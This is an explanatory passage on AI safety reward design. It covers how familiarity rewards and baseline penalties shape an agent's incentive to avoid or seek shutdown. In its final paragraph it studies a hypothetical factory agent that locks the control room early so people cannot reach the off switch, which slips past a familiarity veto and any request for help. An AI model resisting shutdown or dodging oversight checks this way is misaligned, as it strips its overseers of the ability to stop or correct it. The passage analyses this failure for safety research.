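When the logged data doesn't include shutdown, a familiarity reward can lead an agent either to avoid shutdown or to seek it. If the designers treat being off as an unfamiliar state that lasts, the agent has a strong reason to avoid it. If they treat it as the end of the episode, with no further reward, a positive familiarity reward favors staying on and a negative one favors shutdown. The sign can depend on the choice of units, because changing one coordinate from meters to centimeters subtracts about 4.6 from every log density. A reward of 2 per step would then become −2.6.

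The baseline comparison can make shutdown neutral. Krakovna and colleagues assume an action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. If the baseline s′ is the state this action would have produced, an agent that is off is always in s′, so its penalty is zero. In their 2020 paper, they caution that being switched off is hard to represent as a policy in environments without such an action.

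None of these rules removes an incentive created by the task itself. If the factory agent earns reward for every finished part, it stops earning when someone switches it off. Suppose the off switch is in a control room that the agent locks at the end of every shift. Locking the door early would keep people from the switch, but it is a familiar action leading to a familiar state, so it could pass a veto without triggering a request for help.
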